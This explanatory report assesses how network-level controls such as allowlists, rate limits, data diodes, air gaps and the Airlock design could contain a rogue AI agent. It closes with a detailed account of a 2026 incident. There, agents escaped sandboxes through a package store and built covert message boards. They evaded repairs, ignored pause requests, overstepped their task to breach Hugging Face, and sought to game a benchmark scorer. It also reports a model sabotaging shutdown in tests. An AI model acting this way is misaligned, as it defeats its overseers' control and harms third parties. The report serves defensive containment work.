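# Would Network-Level Controls Contain a Rogue AI Agent?

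## What is a rogue AI agent, and what can a network block?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It runs commands on a computer, reads the output and chooses the next command. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and test systems for security holes. A rogue AI agent is one that takes actions its operators did not intend and do not control. Agents work through computers that are usually connected to others, so an obvious remedy is to restrict those connections. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, copy or affect, without necessarily removing or repairing it. Network-level controls try to contain an agent by blocking, filtering or cutting traffic, and they range from one firewall rule in one data centre to disconnecting a whole country.

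The definition leaves out motive, which is usually what people object to in the word "rogue". *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment in 2026 through the one network exit they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The security specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really "running amok". An expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argued that the episode is evidence of capability, not intent, because people designed a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the normal security controls and underestimated the model. That seems right, but a firewall handles a packet the same way whatever the motive behind it. The feature that matters for containment,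 identified in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), is that no one had specifically authorised the actions. Motive does affect how long the trouble lasts, because an agent seeking a test score has a reason to stop once it has the score, while one trying to stay in operation would keep looking for gaps.

"Rogue agent" overlaps with "loss of control", the usual term in laws and policy papers, which has no settled meaning. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) collects definitions that differ on how capable the system has to be and whether people could ever regain control. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term to include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety uses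 the term only for systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. An agent that leaves its test environment to look up the answers meets the bill's definition but falls far short of the statement's.

Stix and colleagues propose grading events instead by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The debate over drastic network controls mostly concerns bounded loss of control, because a deviation rarely justifies them and nothing contains a strict loss of control.

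### What "escape" can mean

Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, a virtual computer inside a real one that offers only the files and connections its owner chose to provide. People say an agent has escaped when it gains access to more of the surrounding system than the designers intended. *ai escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean* explains that this is different from an AI copying itself onto servers across the internet and running there independently, which is what many people picture when they hear that an AI escaped. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types of activity that the headlines conflate.

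Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, which criminals and computer viruses already gain every day. Sourbut notes that anything on the internet is in principle open to break-ins, and that an intruder with ingenuity or a helper can sometimes reach even machines kept off networks altogether. Breaking out means crossing the boundary that the operators set around the agent. An agent given internet access from the start can break in without breaking out, and Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observed that, of the incidents public by early August 2026, only the Hugging Face case involved breaking out. In a full escape, the system keeps running beyond the reach of the organisation that made it, while in an insider infiltration it stays within an organisation and works against it. Sourbut classes both as still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

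A filter on outgoing traffic can hinder a break-in elsewhere, and it is part of the boundary an agent has to cross to break out. It cannot restrict a copy that has fully escaped. There may be nothing for it to block in an infiltration, because the agent can do damage with access that it holds legitimately.

### Where the weights run

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The location of the weights therefore determines who can cut the agent off.

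If the weights run on the developer's own machines, everything the agent does elsewhere starts as traffic through a network exit that the developer owns. This includes any command to a machine it has broken into on another continent. Closing the exit stops the agent from directing activity outside, although ordinary software it has already planted there may keep running. Closing the exit would also confine what Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls a rogue internal deployment, in which the model runs inside the developer's data centre but outside its controls. The author thinks people underrate this possibility. In that case, closing the exit would not protect the code, training runs and colleagues' accounts on the same side of it as the agent.

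If the weights run on machines that someone has rented or stolen elsewhere, the developer's network controls no longer matter. Redwood Research calls this a rogue external deployment, in which the model leaves the data centre, runs on hardware the developer does not control and undergoes further training that removes its safety training. A hosting company, its internet provider or a state could still cut the agent off, but they may not know it is there. The agent's need for hardware works against it and narrows the search. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier system would first have to steal or recreate its weights, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure to run at all.

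A rogue agent is hardest to contain when it has copies in many countries, because no single exit, company or government covers them all. If one country blocks the copies inside it, copies elsewhere are unaffected. A copy can keep running without a connection, but it needs one to affect anything beyond its own machine. Hardware may also become less of an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that each generation brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, accessible machines, and that containment becomes much harder once it is.

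A copy of the weights may not amount to the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may also require shared memory, context or a swarm of subordinate agents, so someone could steal the weights without taking the whole agent. The agent's goals might also be tied to one particular copy, in which case the survival of another copy would not serve them. Tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offer a little evidence. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and it resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". *How to Count AIs* interprets these tests, together with a variant about the model's "only copy", as suggesting that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.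 Results that change with a word or two in the prompt are a weak basis for predicting what copies would do outside tests, so the cautious assumption for a defender is that they would cooperate.

### One web request, step by step

The easiest way to understand what a network can block is to follow a single request, such as a program's attempt to load the page at example.com. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) follow such a request in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. They list eight ways to stop it: three at the two endpoints, four in the networks between them and one in the system that looks up names.

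The program's own computer is the first place where outgoing traffic can be blocked. It is also the weakest place to put a rule against a capable agent, because the agent is running commands on the machine that holds the rule. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports experiments with self-spreading agents inside virtual machines, in which the agent several times modified its own code after failing to break in or replicate. The researchers did not treat any protection inside the virtual machine as a security boundary, and placed all enforcement where the agent could not reach it. Containment therefore depends on controls further along the network path.

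The program starts with a name, such as "example.com", and uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the matching number. It sends the name to a server called a resolver, usually belonging to an employer or internet provider, which either has the answer stored or fetches it from the servers responsible for .com and example.com. A resolver's operator can withhold the answer or give a false one, and an authority over the domain can take the name away from its owner. Both measures are easy to apply but incomplete, because a program that already has the number needs no lookup and, as Barnes and colleagues note, someone who loses a name may use a new one. Seizing a name also disables the mail and any unrelated services under it, sometimes worldwide, including in places where the material was lawful. This collateral damage is called overblocking.

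Once the program has this number, it sends its request in packets, each carrying a destination address and a port number that indicates the kind of service. A firewall compares these with its rules. Simple firewalls treat each packet in isolation, while "stateful" ones keep a record of open connections and can drop incoming packets that belong to none of them. The rules can form a blocklist, which permits every destination except those named, or an allowlist, which permits only those named. This choice probably matters more than any other for containing a rogue agent. A blocklist works only if somebody knows the bad destination in advance, and an agent that adapts can try another. An allowlist leaves the agent only the permitted destinations and any flaws in the device that enforces the list. Barnes and colleagues observe that security sandboxes usually need an allowlist, since the range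 of permitted communication is narrow. The range is wider on the rest of the internet, where blocking an address can block more than intended because one address can serve thousands of unrelated websites.

The packets then need a route across the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which other networks, and routers forward packets accordingly. If a network withdraws an announcement and no other network offers a path, the rest of the internet can no longer reach the addresses in that block. A network along the route can also discard the packets without notifying the sender. Because BGP handles whole blocks of addresses, changing a route affects every program on a machine and usually the neighbouring machines too.

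A device on the network path can try to read the content of packets, which is called deep packet inspection. On the secure web, encryption hides the request for a particular page, so the device can read only the packets' outer labels. An organisation can still inspect the content by using a proxy, a go-between that makes network requests on behalf of a machine with no direct connection. If the organisation sets its machines to trust the proxy's certificate, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This works for an owner who configures the machines, but much less well for an internet provider whose customers configure their own. Inspection can also miss a covert channel, which passes information through something that was not meant to carry it. The proxy is also a program the agent can reach, so the agent might be able to exploit its bugs.

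An operator can still measure and limit the volume of traffic without reading its contents. Capping the speed of a link can greatly hinder the theft of model weights, but it does almost nothing to stop a harmful instruction. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Transferring that file takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days if the operator caps the link at ten megabits per second. A two-kilobyte command crosses the same capped link in under two milliseconds.

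### Three places for a control

Barnes and colleagues stress that anyone who wants to block traffic can normally access only one or two of the components involved. What a control can do therefore depends on where it sits. For a rogue agent, the three places to consider are the exit of a facility, an internet provider or national border, and the global backbone.

Egress controls are rules or devices that restrict traffic leaving a computer, data centre or organisation. At a facility's exit, the operator knows what each machine is for, which makes an allowlist, a compulsory proxy and a cap on volume practical. A mistake there inconveniences few people besides the operator's own staff. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an experiment in which the researchers denied all traffic out of their virtual machines by default, blocked the remaining paths out of the laboratory's servers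 and ran a watchdog program that restored the configuration whenever something disrupted it.

An internet provider cannot know what all its customers use the network for, so an allowlist at that level would nearly end the service. Providers therefore rely on blocklists, and the national filters that states require them to run mostly do too. Often one party decides what to block and another enforces the decision. Barnes and colleagues describe how an aim becomes a law, then a regulation, then an operator's policy and finally a setting on a device, and how each step can have unintended consequences.

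The global backbone comprises the long-distance carriers, exchange points and undersea cables that join national networks together. No single body owns it or can shut it down, but governments have some influence over it through the organisations that allocate names and addresses. During the international response to the DNSChanger malware, a Dutch court ordered the RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and some neighbouring regions, to freeze the accounts of several address holders. Barnes and colleagues report that this raised concern that governments might one day use the same process to deny whole networks access to the internet. The authorities in that case knew which addresses they were after. They might not in an operation against a rogue agent, because an agent that moves between rented machines has no fixed set of addresses.

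### Five outcomes

"Would it contain the agent?" is really five questions, because a control can achieve any of the following and fail at the rest:

1. stopping harmful outward actions, such as breaking into other systems;
2. keeping the weights in;
3. preventing copies of the agent from running;
4. preventing coordination between copies;
5. buying time for people to respond.

The rest of this report uses these five outcomes to assess evidence from data centre firewalls, national filters, computer worms and internet shutdowns.

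A volume cap can keep the weights in while harmful actions get out, and keeping the weights in does not necessarily prevent copies either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent's deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. This requires the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software that the code needs). Inside a data centre that already holds all of these, an agent could start more copies without sending any data out. And if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, a network block can no longer contain them.

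It is uncertain how urgent the problem of self-replication is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute in which measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but these findings predate the incidents of 2026.

If copies of an agent depend on a shared server to coordinate, blocking that server cuts off their communication. But copies that start from the same weights and instructions may behave alike without exchanging messages, and no network control affects that.

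Buying time is the most modest of the five and perhaps the most attainable, but it helps only if somebody notices in time. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. If a transfer takes nine days at ten megabits per second, an operator who reviews outgoing traffic every morning has ample time to catch it, but one who reviews it once a month may not learn of it until three weeks after it finished.

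## How do controls on outbound traffic work, and what can they hold in?

An operator can control the traffic leaving its data centre in ways that range from blocking a short list of addresses to having no outside network connection at all. Stricter controls stop more traffic, including more of what an agent needs for its work. Each control also requires the operator to trust something, whether a list, a program, a piece of hardware or the people who carry disks out of the building.

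### Six controls, from weakest to strictest

An operator who uses a blocklist assumes that somebody has already identified every harmful destination. That assumption is tolerable for ordinary malware, which often contacts a server that defenders already know, but unsafe for an agent that adapts.

An allowlist blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes one for agents that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines. It lets the agent reach only a name server, a gateway that handles its requests to use tools, and usually one outside host, the service that runs the model. The rules list outside hosts by name because the numerical addresses behind a large service keep changing. The operator has to trust every destination on the list. If one of them accepts uploads or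 fetches pages on request, the agent may be able to reach much of the internet through it, even if the list is short.

An inspecting proxy can narrow this gap because it can allow downloads from a site while refusing uploads to it. Podala Narasimha would use one only for tasks that need the internet, with a person's approval, and would normally give no outside connection to sandboxes where agents run code they have written. For servers that run a model, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests the blunter rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request, so the server cannot initiate contact. A proxy's operator has to trust both its rules and its code, which processes whatever the agent sends. Good rules are hard to write. For example, a security test may permit an attack on a practice target but forbid the same attack on a real company,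 and Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that being able to reach a machine does not mean the agent has permission to attack it.

A rate limit applies to all traffic, whatever its content or destination, so an agent gains nothing by disguising a large file as something else. The operator has to trust that the limit covers every exit and that nobody can raise it from inside. For that reason, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry data any faster. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* places this measure at SL4 on a scale of five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

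A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return path. If it points inward, an operator can send in software and data while nothing comes back. Many ordinary internet protocols fail over such a link because they wait for the other side to acknowledge each message. RAND points the diode outward, to carry monitoring logs to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them. An outward link is still an exit, because anything the agent gets written into the logs leaves with them.

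Physical disconnection is the strictest control. In RAND's SL5 version, technicians remove or disable cameras, speakers, antennas and USB ports. Several people must approve any removal of information, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, including what is on disks and paper. Nobody works on the system alone. Disconnection stops all direct action over a network as long as the isolation holds, but security then depends on trusting staff, guards and hardware suppliers. It also rules out selling access to the model online, so RAND exempts models in commercial use from the isolated network. Some output still gets out, because a model is useless unless a person can at least read its answers on a screen.

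### Lampson's confinement problem

All six controls assume that the operator knows the routes by which information can leave. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, explained why this is so difficult in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but the program might also pass the data to the program's owner, generally without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer.

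A program can leak information in obvious ways, such as by sending its owner a message or writing a file that the owner can open later. If it charges for its work, it can also encode information in the amount of the bill. It can even work the computer harder at some moments than at others, so that a second program on the same computer can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for routes like this last one.

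The simplest remedy is total isolation, a rule that the confined program may never call any other program. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. The alternative is an operating system that the customer trusts to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Programs that share a processor, a disk or a cable affect one another's speed, and this sharing makes large computers economical. The main obstacle to guaranteeing zero leakage is that it would require a complete list of those effects.

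Lampson proposed that the customer, rather than the program, should determine what goes into any channel the operator has found. The customer could fix the bill in advance, and the system could slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity to hide the program's real pattern of work. Half a century later, RAND's SL5 measures do much the same. They require a model to take a constant time to answer, and they add noise and delays to external connections. Since full enforcement may take a lot of resources, Lampson also suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage.

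Capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably. Suppose the program signals by making the computer either busy or idle, and other activity causes the receiver to misread a fraction *p* of the signals at random. Information theory gives the capacity in bits per signal:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Adding noise lowers the amount a channel can carry to a limit the operator can calculate, but it doesn't close the channel. If the receiver misreads one signal in ten, each signal still carries 0.53 bits, and a four-kilobyte message sent at ten signals a second would take under two hours. If it misreads 45 in 100, each signal carries about 0.007 bits, and the same message would take a little over five days. Capacity falls to zero only when the receiver misreads half the signals, which is no better than guessing.

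That calculation covers only channels the operator knows about. A hard limit on a cable covers all data passing along it, including data hidden inside legitimate messages. It does not cover anything that leaves by another route, or information encoded in the timing of messages, which needs its own allowance.

Two of Lampson's assumptions fit AI agents imperfectly. He assumes that a confined program keeps no memory between uses, but Podala Narasimha notes that agents increasingly carry notes across sessions. This makes agents harder to confine. Lampson also assumes that somebody outside is listening, and the defender benefits when nobody is. An agent cannot break into a hospital's server by varying the load on its own processor, because nothing at the hospital decodes the signal. Covert channels matter for coordination between copies of an agent and for slow leaks to an accomplice. To harm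 a system that is not cooperating, an agent has to send traffic that the system will accept, and that traffic has to pass the ordinary controls.

### Size divided by rate

Transfer time is the size of the data divided by the rate of the link. The table extends the earlier one-terabyte example (8 × 10¹² bits) to slower links, a smaller weights file and a four-kilobyte message, which can hold several hundred words of instructions.

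| Rate of the link | 1 TB of weights | 100 GB of weights | 4 KB message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 12.7 kilobits per second (5% of 1 TB a year) | 20 years | 2 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 890 bits per second (400 KB an hour) | 285 years | 29 years | 37 seconds |
| 100 bits per second (a person reading) | 2,500 years | 250 years | 5.5 minutes |

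Tightening the limit makes stealing the weights impractical long before it hinders a short command. The limit in the third row, which RAND gives as an example for SL4, would still allow about twelve million four-kilobyte messages out a year. To delay one such message by a day, an operator would have to cut the link to about 0.4 bits per second, and a 100-character reply would then take 35 minutes. The last row uses RAND's estimate of how fast people read. At that rate, even a model whose only outlet is a screen could pass a page of instructions to a willing reader in minutes, but copying its weights would take more than a lifetime.

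Know-how leaks as easily as commands do. In a follow-up report, RAND contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, which are ideas about how to build and train models. These insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so a rogue agent could give outsiders a useful training method without transferring any weights.

The table includes a 100-gigabyte column because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises operators to assume that a copy with only four bits of each weight would still perform decently, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous in models made up of many specialised parts. It recommends treating a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its real size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) gives another, more general reason for a wide margin: compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to move. RAND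 warns that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computers that hold its weights. Its systems look for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. The company aims to set the limit so low that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic says that to set limits it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It intended these protections mainly for sophisticated non-state attackers, but a bandwidth cap would slow a rogue agent just as much, provided the agent could not change the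 cap.

The limit can't be lower than the amount of data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. Some experts whom RAND interviewed considered rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. RAND suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with a hard limit of perhaps fifty accounts. One account would need more than eight years to take out 100 gigabytes, but an agent that controlled all fifty would need two months, so the limit on the total matters more than the individual allowances.

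When a model serves the public, its answers are the largest legitimate outbound flow. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that this flow may be surprisingly small compared with the weights. A common rule is to train a model on about twenty tokens, or word fragments, per parameter. If a trillion-parameter model generates as many tokens for its users as it was trained on, it generates twenty trillion. At ten bits per token, the answers total 25 terabytes, 25 times the size of a one-terabyte weights file. Redwood Research proposes keeping a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The inner system then sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In an optimistic case this takes 0.1 bits per token, and the answers shrink to 250 gigabytes.

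That is a quarter of the weights file but more than the 100 gigabytes in the table, so the limit alone would not prevent a theft that took over the entire output. Redwood Research expects that an attacker could use only a small part of the output, because users would notice if their answers became strange. It concedes that cheaper models, which generate far more text relative to their size, would be harder to protect this way. The author gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to enter the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence.

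Later work proposes stricter limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that the most capable models should only answer questions from a weaker gateway model, within a fixed budget of bits, while the gateway writes the full text for the user. This works because ordinary language compresses far better than weights do. However, it also helps an agent send out a short command, which compresses too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which develops RAND's highest security level into a standard for data centres, includes a hardware cap on traffic leaving the areas that hold weights, in case detection fails.

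### Airlock: a separate machine for the rules

Because volume limits do little against short commands, an operator also has to control where an agent's messages go. The program enforcing those rules usually runs on the same computer as the agent, which is the weakest place for it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft meant to keep the rules in force even if the agent takes over its own machine. The design runs the agent in one virtual machine and the enforcing program, or supervisor, in another. The processor and its built-in software isolate the two machines from each other and from the host computer that runs them.

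The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. When the agent tries to open a connection, a small program intercepts the call and passes it to the supervisor in the other machine. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection through its own network card and relays the data. The agent never receives real passwords or access keys, only fake ones that the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

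Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything in its own machine, including the core of the operating system. Even then, its only connections to the outside would be two to the supervisor, one for network traffic and one for files. They also plan for the supervisor's machine to fail. The supervisor sends its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and it holds back each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has recorded it. An agent that then broke into the supervisor's machine could not erase the record of how it got there. An agent that got around that machine would reach the network without the user's credentials.

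Separating the agent from the supervisor cut the rate at which data moved between them by 51 to 70 per cent compared with running both in one machine, to between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second. On twelve typical agent tasks, each repeated six times, the average time rose by only 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model to reply. Turning on the outside ledger raised the average to 95 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues took these measurements on an inexpensive development board that imitates the necessary Arm processor features in software, since no commercial chip with them was available. They expect hardware with those features to be faster.

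Even the slowest of those rates would carry a terabyte in 33 minutes, so Airlock does not usefully limit how much data leaves. Airlock had no model weights to protect in the tests, because the agent's program called OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. Airlock controls what an agent does through its tools, and whoever runs the model has to guard the weights separately.

Abdollahi and colleagues' guarantees do not cover physical attacks or flaws in the processor or its built-in software. They also require the supervisor's machine to handle everything the agent sends it without error. That machine runs a full Linux kernel, which is so large that it is hard to assume it has no exploitable mistakes. The paper's tests measure speed, and its case for security rests on analysis, so it is still unknown whether the design would withstand a capable agent trying to break it.

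Some covert channels also remain. The agent's machine still has to interact with the host in small ways, and a cooperating host could exchange information with the agent through the values or timing of those interactions. The two could also communicate by competing for shared parts of the processor, which is essentially Lampson's example of the program that varies its workload. These channels need a partner on the host, so they are a limited worry for an agent acting alone and a larger one where many agents share the same computers.

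Misuse of permitted services is probably the most important exclusion. If the policy lets an agent use a code-hosting site, Airlock can confirm that the agent contacted only that site, but it cannot check whether what the agent posted there was harmless. Podala Narasimha borrows a partial solution from earlier work on attacks that hijack agents through the text they read. It requires a person's approval before a session can combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to communicate outside. This limits what an agent can do with a permitted service, but many useful tasks need all three.

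### Does enforcement have to sit beyond the agent's privileges?

Airlock follows a principle often repeated by security engineers, that a rule should run where the program it restrains cannot change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from four popular open-source agent systems: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. IronClaw's developers made security a main goal, and NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a protective layer. All four nevertheless enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Written safety instructions were weaker still, because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

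The study concerns outsiders who hijack an agent, and it looks at file access more than network traffic. Its lesson should still apply to a rogue agent, which has the same privileges as a hijacked one. The adaptive worm experiment relied on the same separation. This evidence suggests that separation is necessary, but a separate control can still fail in at least two ways.

Companies have begun to use agents to manage servers and networks, and an agent with that job might legitimately have the privileges to edit the firewall that confines it. Podala Narasimha's design therefore forbids agents to change the part of the system they run in, and the central server enforces this even if an agent has a stolen access key. The design has not been tested quantitatively.

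An agent may also attack the control through the one connection it needs. Raftari warns that an authorised proxy can be a way around a secure container. Moving the proxy to a separate machine does not remove this risk, but the agent then has to find a flaw in a fairly narrow interface instead of changing a setting.

Since nobody can list every flaw in advance, operators have to keep testing the boundary while agents are running behind it. At SL4, RAND would place software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and to contact a server on the internet. If it ever reaches the server, the operator knows there is a gap. Failure to reach the server is much weaker evidence that there is no gap, because the software tries only the routes its developers thought of, and a capable agent may think of others.

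## What happened in 2026 when AI agents were kept off the internet?

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. Agents got out through the one service that the design left open to them, and in July they used it to break into Hugging Face. The episode tested egress control against agents that adapt. The record is unusually detailed, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came with a technical report that gives the time of many of the steps to the minute.

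### One permitted service

Each agent worked in a container, a walled-off workspace on a shared machine, with a command line and programming tools. Separate network rules limited what the container could reach. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers usually download from public websites. OpenAI's agents instead got packages from an internal store that ran on a commercial product, Artifactory, and fetched them from outside. For some tasks, agents could also get web content through WebCache, a proxy with central rules. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the arrangement as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

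For tasks without WebCache, the allowlist was about as short as it could be while still being useful. But the package store had its own internet connection, and agents in separate sandboxes shared the store, many using the same login. Agents could therefore use it both to reach the internet and to communicate with each other.

### From the first note to the first repair

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent could not open the files without internet access. It tried to make the package store fetch them, failed, and left a stray file in the store. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, wrote a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From the next day onwards, other agents found such notes and added their own. They did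 not need a security flaw to do this, because the shared login let them write files and the store kept them. This was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, but it had far more capacity than his example of a program that varies its workload to send information.

By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the store, partly by using information in the notes. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access around that time, but the activity continued. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a relay, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The response became firmer only after the agents'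 traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running early the next morning. It removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed that day. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through a different, previously unknown flaw. This was less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store began running and less than a day after the evaluations resumed.

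The agents recreated the message board the same day, this time putting their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents during the weeks when the first board and the first way out existed, and thinks that training probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, rebuilding the server fixed only part of the problem, because it removed the old messages but the model had already learned that looking for such a channel could be useful.

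The clearest example of what the network rules could and could not do came on 9 July, when an agent that had taken control of the machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package store.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The test includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

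Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

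OpenAI says the agents' search for solutions online was a main cause of the incident. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. They had soon discovered how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task honestly. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score and had no reason to keep running after the test.

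A blocklist could have done little to stop the attack. Agents found 14 working logins for Hugging Face in a public dataset and combined them with unknown flaws in the platform to run commands on 41 of its servers. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They controlled the hijacked servers indirectly, by leaving instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The servers collected the instructions there and posted the results. To block that traffic by destination, a defender would have had to block one of the most widely used sites in AI research. The agents also relayed requests through ordinary public web tools and through a testing application that another company's customer had put online.

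A limit on outbound volume would not have helped much either. Agents moved private data, including a 731-megabyte file, but they mostly downloaded it, and the requests they sent out were short.

The agents coordinated, but inconsistently. One acted as an organiser and, when active, posted about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. Some read the board, judged the attack unethical and left, and agents sometimes acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside its task and held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. *How to Count AIs* had suggested that copies of a model may treat each other's interests as their own. These copies cooperated more than their operators intended, but less than they would have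 if a single agent had controlled them all. Much of what they achieved together depended on one shared server.

### Eleven days to notice, ten more to finish

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, not the traffic to Hugging Face, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained access. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to a group of machines in the research systems. On 20 July, the two companies found that they had been investigating the same stolen credentials.

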